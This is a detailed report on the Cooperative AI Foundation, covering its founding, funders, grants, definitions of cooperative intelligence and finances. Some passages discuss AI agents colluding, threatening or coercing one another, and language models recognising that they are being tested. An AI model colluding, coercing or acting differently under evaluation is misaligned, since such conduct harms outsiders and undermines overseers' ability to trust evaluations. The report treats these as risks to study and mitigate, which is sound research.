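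The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research group that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale, gave a more detailed account. CLR staff advised CERR on its grants, and wrote in CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* that CERR had made the $15 million commitment "based in part on our recommendations". Three CLR employees then formed a transition team to set up the foundation. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had been a summer fellow at CLR, joined them later. Donnelly, the fifth prospective trustee, chaired CLR's board.

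CLR also had a reason to claim credit, since it was asking for donations in the same document. But it admitted that, as an adviser, it had made no progress on investigating causes systematically and had mostly looked into opportunities "that we learned about through our existing network". If that applies to the foundation, the funder's advisers heard of the idea through people they already knew, whom CLR did not name.

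CLR had published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI at the end of 2019, a year before the paper went online but a few months after the paper's first draft. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, written around the time of the workshop, CLR planned to "build a field around bargaining in artificial learners", using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. It was also considering an academic institute and had contacted several universities.

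The two groups had plenty of chances to meet. In the second half of 2020, CLR staff gave talks at the Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI was then based, and at OpenAI, where Amodei had worked. Conitzer presented a paper at the NeurIPS workshop with Caspar Oesterheld, who had developed some of its ideas while working at one of CLR's predecessors. Dafoe wrote a paper with CLR researchers in 2021.

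At the end of 2020, CLR wrote that it "will begin" to make grant recommendations to CERR, so its advice on the foundation probably dates from the following four or five months. That is quick for a pledge of this size, which suggests that the people involved were already talking when the paper appeared or started very soon afterwards.

On this evidence, the paper was an important cause of the foundation but probably not a sufficient one. The foundation took its name and programme from the paper, whose authors brought in most of the future board. The money came from a funder whose advisers already wanted to build a neighbouring field and might well have recommended spending on it without the paper. The description of the foundation as "inspired by" the paper is well supported. It is reasonable to say that the paper "resulted in" the foundation if this means that this particular foundation would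 not have existed otherwise, but nobody has published enough to test that.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he "helped found" the organisation, but did not describe how. No public account identifies who approached whom or gives the date CERR agreed to pay. None explains why CERR wanted a separate charity when it could fund a university directly and did so that same year.

### The first two grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation reported in its *Announcements* that its first major grant, of $500,000, would support the new Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Conitzer. CERR would provide another $3 million directly. The university's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* confirms both gifts.

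The foundation's share was thus a seventh of the total, and its own money came from CERR's pledge. CLR listed the $3 million among the grants that CERR had made partly on its advice, and said it had helped to set up both FOCAL and the foundation. FOCAL looks rather like the academic institute that CLR had been considering a year earlier. The foundation's first award seems to have been a small part of a project that its funder was already backing, so it is weak evidence of what the trustees would have chosen by themselves.

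The case for the lab was independent of those connections. Conitzer told the university that independent AI systems did not yet interact in many situations, but that he expected them to do so in a lot more. A lab that takes several years to recruit staff and develop theory has good reason to start before then.

The second award, of $200,000, supported Christian Schroeder de Witt, who was joining Jakob Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford as its first postdoctoral researcher. The group studies agents that must account for other agents' learning and may influence it. Schroeder de Witt also worked on combining such methods with simulations for climate policy.

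The foundation's later list of grants gives the Oxford award as £166,370 and names both men as recipients. At the exchange rates CLR used in December 2021, that was about $221,000, a tenth more than the announced sum. The award may have grown, or the two figures may reflect exchange rates on different dates. The sterling figure is probably more reliable, since the grant went to a British university and the list is the later record.

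Neither grant came from an open call. The foundation said on the page announcing them that it was not yet able to accept applications. In the meantime, it offered smaller grants for urgent or otherwise exceptional cases through an online form. It asked people with other enquiries to write to Hammond and expect delays.

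## How the foundation defined cooperative intelligence

CAIF uses the phrase "cooperative intelligence" to tell applicants what research it will fund. The phrase has been in its mission since the launch, but CAIF has still not fully defined it.

### The wordings side by side

When it launched in May 2021, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) planned to support research that would improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI systems "for the benefit of all of humanity", and its funder endorsed the mission in the same words. The phrase ends with "all humanity" on CAIF's early website and just "all" on the later one. In November 2022 CAIF adopted its charitable objects, the legally binding statement of its purposes, which are on the Charity Commission's *Governing document* page. The trustees restate the mission in their annual reports, including the *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements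 for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*. CAIF (2024) also restated it in a strategy for that year.

| Text | What CAIF supports | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Launch page, May 2021 | "research that will improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI systems" | "all of humanity" |
| Early website | the same, with "advanced AI" for "advanced AI systems" | "all humanity" |
| Charitable objects, November 2022 | research into AI, with a focus on cooperative intelligence; safe use, development and regulation of AI | "the public" |
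| Trustees' reports for 2023 and 2024 | "research and practice that has the potential to improve" cooperative intelligence | "all" |
| Strategy, September 2024 | "research and practice that will improve" it | "all" |
| Later website | "research that will improve" it | "all" |

None of these documents gives a reason for dropping "humanity". The change came after March 2022, when a seminar announcement still had the longer wording, and before the trustees' report on 2023. The new wording could include animals, or AI systems whose welfare might matter. But CAIF's explanation of the phrase, which is about taking different perspectives and values into account, otherwise stayed the same, so CAIF may simply have wanted a shorter phrase.

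The addition of "practice" is easier to understand. In their report on 2023, the trustees divided CAIF's strategy into helping to produce research and helping to spread or apply it. They prioritized production because the field was still new.

The objects commit CAIF to advancing education and research for the public benefit, "in particular (but not exclusively)" through research on AI and related fields that focuses on cooperative intelligence, and to sharing the useful results. They also commit it to protecting public health and safety by promoting safe ways to use, develop and regulate AI systems. A final clause defines cooperative intelligence as "methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation (with other AI systems and/or with humans)".

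CAIF uses the word "skills" on its website and "methods" in its charitable objects. The legal definition fits institutions better, because a method could be a contract or a voting rule, whereas a skill belongs to somebody. The words in brackets seem to assume that an AI system is one of the parties, which would leave out a translation program that helps two people talk. CAIF can probably fund such work anyway, because of the words "not exclusively". In the 2024 report the trustees quoted this definition with "people" in place of "humans". The registered text still has "humans", but the difference doesn't seem to matter.

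The trustees' vision is nearly the same in the 2023 and 2024 reports, apart from very different openings. They hope for a future in which humanity understands cooperative intelligence well, applies that understanding and avoids the worst cooperation failures involving AI, with CAIF as the hub of a large research field. In 2023 they began with the spread of AI, which could lead to catastrophic coordination failures or give people better tools for coordinating. In 2024 they began with a passage from that year's strategy. According to the passage, everything people have achieved, from agriculture to digital technology, is due to cooperation, while war and climate change result from failures to cooperate.

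The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 report also redefines cooperative AI as "the study and development of cooperative intelligence in advanced AI systems". Dafoe and colleagues had defined the field by its aim of improving joint welfare. The new definition omits welfare, so readers learn little from it unless "cooperative intelligence" is clearly defined separately.

### What CAIF means by each term

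The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) explains its mission phrase by phrase on its website. "Supporting research" includes grants, workshops, prizes, teaching materials and help for students. "Improvements" should be long-term, over the next 10 to 20 years or more, and counterfactual, meaning unlikely without CAIF's support. If a grant allowed a laboratory to publish a way to detect collusion in 2029 instead of 2030, the counterfactual improvement would be the extra year of use, not the method itself.

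"Advanced AI" covers the best present systems, the more powerful ones CAIF expects in 10 to 20 years, and the networks of people and organisations around them. The early website gave the same 10-to-20-year range. The later version was online about four years after the launch, so taken literally, it moved the target from the 2030s to between 2035 and 2045, although AI was improving quickly in the meantime. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) summarises a talk in which Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, gave more flexible advice. He suggested that researchers consider how future AI capabilities could change the importance of different problems.

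CAIF uses "cooperative intelligence" to mean the skills that help people, machines or organisations cooperate, and says researchers still have to work out exactly what those skills are. It calls "the benefit of all" its fundamental concern and warns that some advances in cooperative AI may not benefit everyone, but it gives no rule for weighing some people's gains against others' losses.

CAIF chooses between possible projects by considering their importance, neglectedness and tractability, as a growing number of philanthropic organisations do. Work is important if it is likely to contribute much to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all, neglected if nobody else is likely to do it, and tractable if the area lends itself especially well to progress. CAIF also wants to leave some room for curiosity and luck, because it is hard to predict which research will matter.

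These standards differ from the usual academic ones. Suppose three groups are racing to prove the same theorem about auctions. The theorem may be important to economists and is evidently tractable, but one of the groups will prove it whether or not CAIF funds the work, and the result may do little to make AI systems cooperate. The money might be better spent on a set of test environments, even if building them wouldn't advance anyone's academic career.

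The tests are harder to apply. Judging how much a project adds to cooperative intelligence requires knowing what that is, and judging neglectedness requires a guess about what AI companies will do. In their 2026 call for proposals, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its larger partners expect market forces to deal with some problems of interacting agents and others to "fall through the gaps". Expecting gaps seems reasonable for harms to outsiders, which a company may have little reason to prevent. It is less convincing for skills that customers will pay for, such as understanding people, which a company that sells shopping agents has a strong reason to improve.

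### A broad definition and a strict one

CAIF's website definition covers almost any research involving more than one agent, so it gives a funder little basis for turning down proposals. It clearly includes a translation program and a robot that gives way to people in corridors. It arguably also includes a poker program that reads its opponents well, since the same skill would help in a negotiation.

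A CAIF employee, writing in a personal capacity in the EA Forum post *Cooperative AI*, preferred a stricter definition, under which an agent has cooperative intelligence if it can achieve its own goals while also promoting social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of agent. CAIF has sometimes described its remit in similar terms. Its *Cooperative AI and Governance* describes the aim as helping people achieve higher social welfare in settings with several agents and mixed motives.

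The stricter version rules out a program that wins every negotiation by bullying, but it requires a measure of welfare. Suppose a buyer and a seller can agree on a deal worth 7 to the buyer and 1 to the seller, or on one worth 3 to each. The first is better if we add up the gains (8 against 6), and the second is better if we care most about whoever does worst (3 against 1). Adding the gains also assumes that a point is worth the same to both, which is hard to check.

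It also requires a choice of environments. Suppose agent X captures 90% of the possible gains when haggling but only 20% when organising a group, and agent Y captures 50% in both. X has the higher simple average, 55% to 50%. If organising a group counts twice as much as haggling, X's average falls to about 43% and Y is ahead.

### Attempts to make it precise

Researchers were proposing definitions like this well before CAIF existed. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) separates competitive social intelligence, the ability to perform as well as possible when others compete for the same rewards, from cooperative social intelligence, the ability to do so when others share the same rewards. This distinction leaves out the mixed cases CAIF cares about most, such as two crews that fish the same lake but keep separate catches.

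In March 2022 Jesse Clifton, who worked for CAIF and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London, gave a seminar on the problem. According to CAIF's announcement, *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), they planned to argue that CAIF could not tell whether it was making the right kind of progress unless it could rigorously define and measure cooperative intelligence, and to present early-stage work on both. In their report on 2023, the trustees were still planning further work on the definition. CAIF's online course also treats the question as open. In its *Cooperative Agents* material, students have to attempt a formal definition of a cooperative agent and are warned that this is "tricky".

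The most developed attempt at a definition came out of the Concordia Contest. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) builds on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It adds a wide range of other agents and counts only goals that represent mutual gains. Clifton and Hammond co-wrote the paper.

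To turn this into a test, Smith and colleagues separated the rules of each scenario from the other agents in it, so that they could vary both. In "resident" runs, most participants are copies of the agent under test, and the rest follow a fixed strategy, which may be generous, stubborn or conditional on what others do. These runs test whether the agent keeps cooperating when others do not. In "visitor" runs, the agent is in the minority and has to recognise and adapt to other agents' customs. The contestants knew how the scoring worked but not which scenarios they would face in the final evaluation.

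The score is the share of participants who play cooperative strategies. If four out of five workers join a strike, the score is 4/5, however much the strike is worth to each of them. This avoids comparing one worker's welfare with another's, but only because the designers have decided beforehand which choices count as cooperative. The score leaves out the employer, who loses from the strike. It also doesn't depend on why agents cooperate, so an agent that frightened the others into joining could score as well as one that convinced them.

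In the contest, some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Persuasion and norm enforcement would also be useful to a manipulative agent, so a higher score would not necessarily be desirable.

Cecilia Tilli, who manages research and grants at CAIF, doubts that simulated games should be the main test. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she writes that language models are highly sensitive to how a game is worded, have probably been trained on the classic games, and may recognise that they are being tested. An agent may also cooperate only because it lacks the strategic skill to see what it could gain by defecting. She would rather measure specific properties, such as whether an agent keeps its promises when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and study separately how each property affects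 the outcome. Researchers could then use simulations to test predictions about those effects. Her list groups credibility with coerciveness and does not label either as good or bad.

Tilli's approach might miss abilities that no agent has by itself. *Collective Cooperative Intelligence* defines cooperation as a group's ability to act together voluntarily for a common interest, even when selfishness is more tempting. A conference version of Tilli's proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, partly addresses this by adding properties that appear only when agents interact. Neither version combines the properties into a single measure of cooperative intelligence.

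### A threat that works because it is credible

The main difficulty with improving cooperative skills is that many of them are dual-use, meaning they can serve harmful ends as well as good ones. Suppose B holds 10 and A holds nothing. A demands 4 and threatens to do something that would make A lose 1 and B lose 6 if B refuses.

If A cannot bind itself to the threat, B should refuse to pay. A would then back down, because carrying out the threat would cost it 1 and gain it nothing. If A can bind itself, B pays, because paying leaves B with 6 and refusing leaves B with 4.

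| What happens | A ends with | B ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cannot commit, and B refuses | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A can commit, and B pays | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A can commit, and B refuses anyway | −1 | 4 | 3 |

The ability to commit therefore doesn't increase the total payoff here. At best it shifts 4 from B to A, and at worst it reduces the total by 7. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the same ability could raise each player's payoff from 1 to 3.

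Threats can be worth making even if they usually fail. If B refuses with probability p, A gains 4(1 − p) − p on average, which is positive when p is below 0.8. If B refuses three times out of four, A still gains 0.25 per attempt on average, while B's average falls from 10 to 4.5.

Understanding also helps A. If the act would make B lose only 3, B could refuse and keep 7, so A has to find an act that would make B lose more than 4.

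B could protect itself by committing first never to pay. A would then lose 1 and gain nothing by committing to the threat, so it would leave B alone. But this gives each side a reason to commit quickly, and if both do so before learning what the other has done, they end with −1 and 4. In *Back-fire Risks*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, students have to give examples of such a "commitment race" and explain what can go wrong.

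### Differential progress

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) favors differential progress. It wants to support research that advances abilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to abilities that are also useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. Clifton and Martin had argued for this in their 2022 seminar, which CAIF links to from its website. The early website had no passage about differential progress.

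The Cooperative AI Foundation's course explains the idea with cars and seat belts. The number of road deaths depends partly on whether fast cars arrive before or after seat belts. A society can therefore gain from speeding up a safety technology even if it cannot stop the dangerous one. This is difficult because few people would have thought of seat belts before the first crashes.

In the threat example, a differential improvement might be a contract system that requires both parties' signatures, much as Dafoe and colleagues had suggested for commitments. The players in the prisoner's dilemma would both sign. B would never sign A's threat, so B would keep the 10. But two firms that want to fix prices would also sign. CAIF acknowledges in the course that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion.

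Norms depend on punishment, and an agent that could never punish anybody would be easy to exploit. But an agent that can fine defectors can also threaten to fine people who have done nothing wrong. The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes that essentially all abilities to influence others are dual-use, and that this is a good reason for caution as long as nobody is confident of having solved alignment.

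One possible solution is to work on agents' tendencies as well as their capabilities. However, the same tendency may be good in some situations and bad in others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness, which can support cooperation or contribute to conflict. Tilli also doubts that the tendencies of current models are very informative, because developers mostly train these models to be helpful and harmless and may train later agents for other purposes.

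*Cooperative AI* offers a different defence. It accepts that the abilities are dangerous, but argues that other people are developing them anyway, so the field should study them and try to steer their development. This is a good argument for testing how well existing models can deceive or coerce, but a weaker one for a project that would make agents better at persuasion, since that could speed up the development it was supposed to steer.

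CAIF describes what differential progress would look like in cooperative AI as a question without a clear answer yet. According to the course, researchers often consider the risks each time they choose a direction or decide whether to publish, and CAIF advises them to consult colleagues who care about safety. CAIF also funds research on the question. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, it invites proposals on how far differential development is possible at all, and is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that separate desirable uses of an ability from undesirable ones. If research showed that the two could not be separated, CAIF would have to rethink a good part of its case for improving cooperative intelligence.

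### Risk beside cooperation

In its 2024 strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation described its work more cautiously than before, writing that it sought to "control" cooperation and not simply to "encourage" it, because cooperation between AI systems might sometimes be undesirable.

In February 2025 the foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues. The report divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite having the same goal, as when two delivery robots from one firm block each other in a corridor. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as between pricing programs that ought to compete.

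They also described seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- information that some agents have and others lack;
- network effects, where a small change spreads through many connected agents;
- selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour;
- feedback loops and other unstable dynamics;
- difficulties with commitment and trust;
- abilities or goals that emerge only in a group;
- new kinds of security threat.

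The 2020 paper was mostly about how to give agents more power to commit, whereas Hammond and colleagues list threats and extortion alongside the losses that occur when agents cannot make credible promises. Their suggestions for research include limiting agents' power to commit, as well as building institutions that help agents trust one another. In the threat example, a limit would protect B's 10, but in the prisoner's dilemma it could leave both players with 1.

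The report is good evidence of how broadly CAIF's staff interpret the mission, since Hammond led it and the trustees called it a "flagship" in their plans. It is weaker evidence of what the trustees believe, because not all 44 authors endorsed every claim and the report's disclaimer also covers the trustees and funders. The report also acknowledges that it almost entirely neglects the possible benefits of systems with many agents, including helping people who want to cooperate.

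In 2024, before the material was published, CAIF presented a shortened draft to the experts writing the European Union's code of practice for AI. CAIF says later versions of the code included most of its additions on multi-agent risks. This work was well within its charitable objects, which had covered public safety and the regulation of AI since 2022.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has since given risk at least equal emphasis. Its *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) names two central strands of the field: avoiding systemic risks from the interactions of AI agents, and building tools that help people cooperate. The 2026 fund focuses more on risk. CAIF and its partners mention opportunities for cooperation in the background to the call, but the fund is for work on understanding, evaluating and controlling the dangers of large populations of agents. CAIF's homepage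 lists a seminar for 5 November 2026 on how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce one another, and a post about CoopEval, a new framework for comparing mechanisms that help agents cooperate.

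## The funder and its $15 million pledge

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has received most of its money from an association in Basel, Switzerland. The association has had three names since 2019 and made its $15 million pledge under the first.

### One association, three names

The association entered the Swiss commercial register on 18 September 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). According to Moneyhouse, a business directory that copies the register, the association changed its name to Polaris Ventures on 1 July 2022. OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a copy of the register data from June 2026, lists the present name with the same registration number. All three names therefore belong to one legal entity, so the 2021 pledge has stayed with the same organisation.

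The latest change, from Polaris Ventures to Macroscopic Ventures, most likely came in 2024 or early 2025. Moneyhouse's copy still has the old name and gives the association's age as four years, so it dates from September 2023 or later. The EA Forum's community wiki entry, *Polaris Ventures*, also kept the old name after an edit in December 2023. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (aog and zdgroff, 2025), published on 29 May 2025, names Macroscopic Ventures as a partner in a programme on whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. The Cooperative AI Foundation's website now credits the 2021 pledge to Macroscopic Ventures, although the funder did not have that name at the time.

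### Why it pays for research on cooperation

Under its statutes, the association exists to improve the quality of life of future generations as fully as possible, in particular by promoting research on how to avoid technological risks. The statutes single out research on AI, decision theory, game theory, priority-setting, moral philosophy, population ethics, and peace and conflict. The version in force in June 2026 is almost identical, but one new sentence also allows the association to work to protect animals and reduce their suffering.

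The funder's public descriptions of itself have changed more than its statutes. In 2021 it mentioned only research on the lives of future generations. In a job advertisement online in April 2026, Macroscopic Ventures listed three fields: AI (including cooperative AI and the welfare of AI systems), the dangers from fanatical ideologies and malevolent people, and animal welfare. Idealist's directory profile *Macroscopic Ventures* adds the hope of "a future guided by reason and compassion".

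The funder endorsed CAIF's mission in 2021 without arguing for it, but the connection is fairly easy to infer from the statutes. If AI systems come to negotiate for companies and governments, conflict between them is a technological risk, and game theory and conflict research are the obvious ways to study it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which advised the funder on grants, gave a fuller argument in its review of 2020. It was worried about bargaining failure, in which AI systems fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them. Suppose two systems have to divide a gain of 10 between two companies. Each can ask for an even split or hold out for 7. If both ask for an even split, they get 5 each. If only one holds out, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both hold out, the talks fail and neither gets anything.

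Now suppose each system starts out 80% confident that the other will ask for an even split. Holding out is then worth 5.6 on average, against 4.6 for asking for an even split, so both hold out and get nothing. Both systems calculated correctly, but their starting beliefs, or priors, were incompatible. The game also has two stable outcomes, 7–3 and 3–7, and each system may expect the one that favours it. CLR thought AI developers might reduce such risks by coordinating on certain features of their systems, such as compatible priors. Companies whose systems fail to agree lose a deal, but a failure between systems acting for armed states could lead to a war that affects the quality of future lives.

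By the end of 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was also looking for ways to shape AI systems' values, if only roughly, so that they would bargain cooperatively even if they were otherwise misaligned. This would be a kind of insurance, which gives a funder a reason to pay for work on cooperation as well as alignment. However, CLR was not especially confident. It thought its best ideas for preventing extreme suffering were either indirect, such as paying for more research, or too fragile to act on yet. A foundation that builds up a research field is one such indirect measure.

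CLR's argument is probably a decent guide to why the funder wanted CAIF to exist, because the two bodies were very close. CLR attributed its good financial position in 2021 mainly to CERR and warned that it might face serious difficulties without that support. The president of the funder's board, Ruairi Donnelly, and two other members, David Althaus and Jonas Vollmer, sat on CLR's board at some point in 2021. CLR's two focus areas for that year, conflict involving advanced AI and malevolent actors, are both among the funder's priorities today. These ties also mean that CLR was not a disinterested adviser. The funder's reasoning may still differ from CLR's, since CLR concentrates on suffering on an astronomical scale, whereas the funder's statutes have the broader aim of improving future lives.

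### What it owns and what it gives away

The Swiss register gives no figures for the association's wealth. Most of the public estimates come from successive edits to an EA Forum wiki entry (2021), and the last one below comes from CryptoSlate's news report *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* (2023).

| Date | Estimated wealth | The $15 million pledge as a share |
|---|---|---|
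| Late 2020 | about $45 million | 33% |
| Late May 2021 | about $350 million | 4% |
| September 2021 | about $550 million | 3% |
| July 2022 | about $200 million | 8% |
| Early 2023 | about $150 million | 10% |

These figures are rough. The first three are for equity (assets minus debts), and the last two are for assets. The wiki's editors cite CLR's 2020 review for the $45 million, but the version on CLR's website does not include that number. For 2021, they may have used the funder's own transparency page, which they list as a reference. Large swings are plausible in any case, because the entry describes the 2021 wealth as mostly illiquid, meaning the association could not quickly turn it into cash.

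If the estimates are roughly right, $15 million was a third of the funder's wealth at the end of 2020, when CLR was about to start recommending grants, but only about 4% by the month CERR announced the pledge. Such a sudden gain could help explain why a new funder pledged so much so quickly. Illiquid wealth would also have been a practical reason to pay in instalments.

The association gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a later version of the wiki entry. Recipients over the years have included CLR, the Institute for Law and AI, and a New York University programme on the minds of animals and AI systems. The funder, by then a team of 14, said in its job advertisement that it planned to spend up to $100 million "this year" and significantly more later. The $100 million is a ceiling and includes investments, so it is not directly comparable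 with the 2025 grants figure.

The funder invested early in Anthropic, whose head, Dario Amodei, was a prospective trustee of CAIF. CLR had recommended both the investment and the pledge. The wiki entry lists Anthropic's Series A and Series B, the company's first two big fundraising rounds. The funder has not disclosed how much it invested or whether it still holds the shares. A valuable stake in an AI company would help explain how an association with perhaps $150 million in early 2023 could plan to spend up to $100 million in a single year. The advertisement mentions "novel regulatory questions around AI-related investments", which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

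### Where the wealth came from

The *Wall Street Journal* traced much of the funder's wealth to a cryptocurrency in an early 2023 report, which is the main public account of that wealth. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises the report. Donnelly, a co-founder of the association, was an early employee of the trading firm Alameda Research and in 2019 became chief of staff at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to Alameda. FTX offered early employees its own digital token, FTT, at 5 cents each, some weeks before public trading opened at $1.

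Donnelly's lawyer told the newspaper that his client had asked FTX to exchange $562,000 of his salary for 11.2 million tokens. At Donnelly's request, FTX sent the tokens to the association. The association made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX, according to the newspaper, which relied on the association's financial statements and people familiar with the matter. Unnamed sources also told the newspaper that most of the association's wealth came from this transfer, according to CryptoPotato, a trade news site.

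At the opening price of $1, the 11.2 million tokens were worth $11.2 million, twenty times what they had cost but far less than any of the estimates in the table. CryptoSlate's version, in which the association sold the tokens at $1 and made $150 million, therefore cannot be right. The association may have kept some tokens until the price was much higher, done well from other investments, or received other gifts. No public account breaks down the total by source.

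Who gave the tokens also matters because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the following month those in charge of the company said they would seek the return of its gifts to charities. The newspaper, citing the financial statements, described the transfer as a grant. Jason Halperin, Donnelly's lawyer, replied that the tokens stood for his client's unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds", which would mean the gift came from an employee and not from the exchange. He added that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. Halperin's law firm, Mintz, reported his reply in *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*.

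The bankruptcy also cut the association off from about $30 million of its roughly $150 million, which was in a frozen FTX account, according to CryptoSlate. The article describes both a request to unlock the account and an attempt to sell the rights to it for a fraction of their value. The amount the association eventually recovered is not public. Even without the account, it would have had about $120 million left, eight times its whole pledge to CAIF, and it was still paying instalments to the charity in 2024.

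### What the pledge promised

The funder wrote on the launch page that it had "committed $15 million USD in support of" the foundation. That wording could cover costs that others paid on the foundation's behalf, as well as payments to the charity itself. For example, CLR staff worked on setting up CAIF, and nobody has said whether their time counted towards the total.

The word "initial" on the launch page suggests that more money might follow, but it is not a commitment to give more. CAIF has dropped the word from its current website.

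Neither party has published an agreement, so it is unknown when the payments were due, whether CAIF had to meet any targets to receive them, whether the funder could withdraw, and whether the promise was legally binding. It is also unclear how the $15 million relates to the four-year commitment of $11.4 million in CAIF's later reports. The $11.4 million could be what remained of the original pledge after the first payments, which would make those payments $3.6 million, or it could be a separate promise.

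The pledge's value to CAIF also depends on the exchange rate, because CAIF keeps its accounts in pounds. At the rates CLR used in December 2021, $15 million was worth about £11.3 million. If the pound rose to $1.40, the same sum would be worth £10.7 million, a difference large enough to pay for several small grants. Whether the funder would make up such a shortfall is also unpublished.

### Other funders

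CAIF does not appear to have announced another large funder in 2025. The clearest change came on 11 June 2026, when it opened a call for research on large populations of AI agents. Its partners in the call are Google DeepMind; Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds unconventional research; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the call.

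The call offers up to $10 million in total, with awards of up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in the other. The partners want to fund realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, and research on how networks of agents fail. They also want to fund stress tests of the systems that agents use to establish identity and reputation, and ways of monitoring agents after companies release them. Applications closed on 9 August, and the partners expected to announce the awards in the autumn.

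The announcement of the joint call does not specify whether the partners will pay researchers directly or through CAIF. If they paid directly, little or none of the money would enter the charity's accounts. Payment through CAIF would make its income look much larger without giving it more to spend as it chose. The call shows that bigger institutions will put money into a subject CAIF has promoted, but it is weak evidence that CAIF could pay its own staff and running costs without Macroscopic Ventures.

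## What the accounts show about income and spending

Between June 2021 and the end of 2024, CAIF recorded £7.15 million in donations and spent £4.46 million, more than two-thirds of it on grants. The table covers four accounting periods. The figures for the first two come from CAIF's accounts for the second half of 2022, which also cover its first year.

| Period | Donated income | Total spending | Grants made (part of spending) | Reserves at end |
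|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2022 | £413,991 | £292,021 | £241,779 | £126,704 |
| July to December 2022 | £2,423,939 | £91,509 | £12,750 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,948,409 | £2,345,257 | £1,811,577 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,360,012 | £1,731,887 | £1,028,238 | £2,720,897 |
| Total | £7,146,351 | £4,460,674 | £3,094,344 | |

Reserves are what CAIF would have left if it collected everything it was owed and paid everything it owed. Over the whole period, CAIF had a total income of £7,181,571, including £35,220 of other income, mostly for events. It spent £4,460,674, leaving reserves of £2,720,897.

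### Whether CAIF has an endowment

CAIF has no endowment fund. A charity must show an endowment as a separate fund, but all of CAIF's money at the end of 2024 was in a single unrestricted fund, which the trustees may spend on any of the charity's purposes. The Charity Commission's figures, which begin in July 2022, show no endowment income. The £413,991 that CAIF received in its first year, before those figures begin, was also unrestricted.

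An endowment also normally earns investment income, but CAIF earned £4 in the second half of 2022, £924 in 2023 and nothing in 2024. So CAIF has never had an endowment in the accounting sense, and it is wrong to use the word on its website.

The difference affects how long the charity can last. If CAIF had received $15 million in 2021 and invested it, it could have spent 4% a year, or $600,000 (about £470,000 at $1.27 to the pound), more or less indefinitely. That would not have covered even the £703,649 that CAIF spent in 2024 on things other than grants. A pledge paid in instalments supports a larger charity for a few years, but the charity then needs a new pledge.

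CAIF has also given up some income by keeping its money in accounts that pay no interest. Its bank balance was £3.6 million at the start of 2024 and nearly £4.0 million at the end. At 4% interest, which was below the Bank of England's base rate throughout that year, the average balance would have earned about £150,000. The Charity Commission's register lists an investment policy for CAIF, so the trustees have presumably considered the question, but they gave no reason in their annual report for avoiding interest-bearing accounts. Even the money due to be paid out fairly soon could have earned interest in an instant-access account.

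### The four-year commitment and the $15 million

In their report on 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees described that year's £1,948,409 as a tranche of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures, as the funder was then called. A year later they described the 2024 tranche as $3.0 million of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. The two totals are almost certainly the same commitment in different currencies, because they imply an exchange rate of $1.27 to the pound, the same rate as between the $3.0 million tranche and the £2.36 million in the 2024 accounts.

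The trustees did not say in either report when the four years began. If 2023 was the first year, CAIF had recorded £4.31 million of the commitment by the end of 2024 and could expect another £4.64 million over 2025 and 2026. If the large donation in late 2022 was the first payment, CAIF had recorded £6.73 million by the end of 2024 and could expect only another £2.22 million, in 2025. Both versions are consistent with four roughly equal payments, since a quarter of the £8.95 million commitment is £2.24 million.

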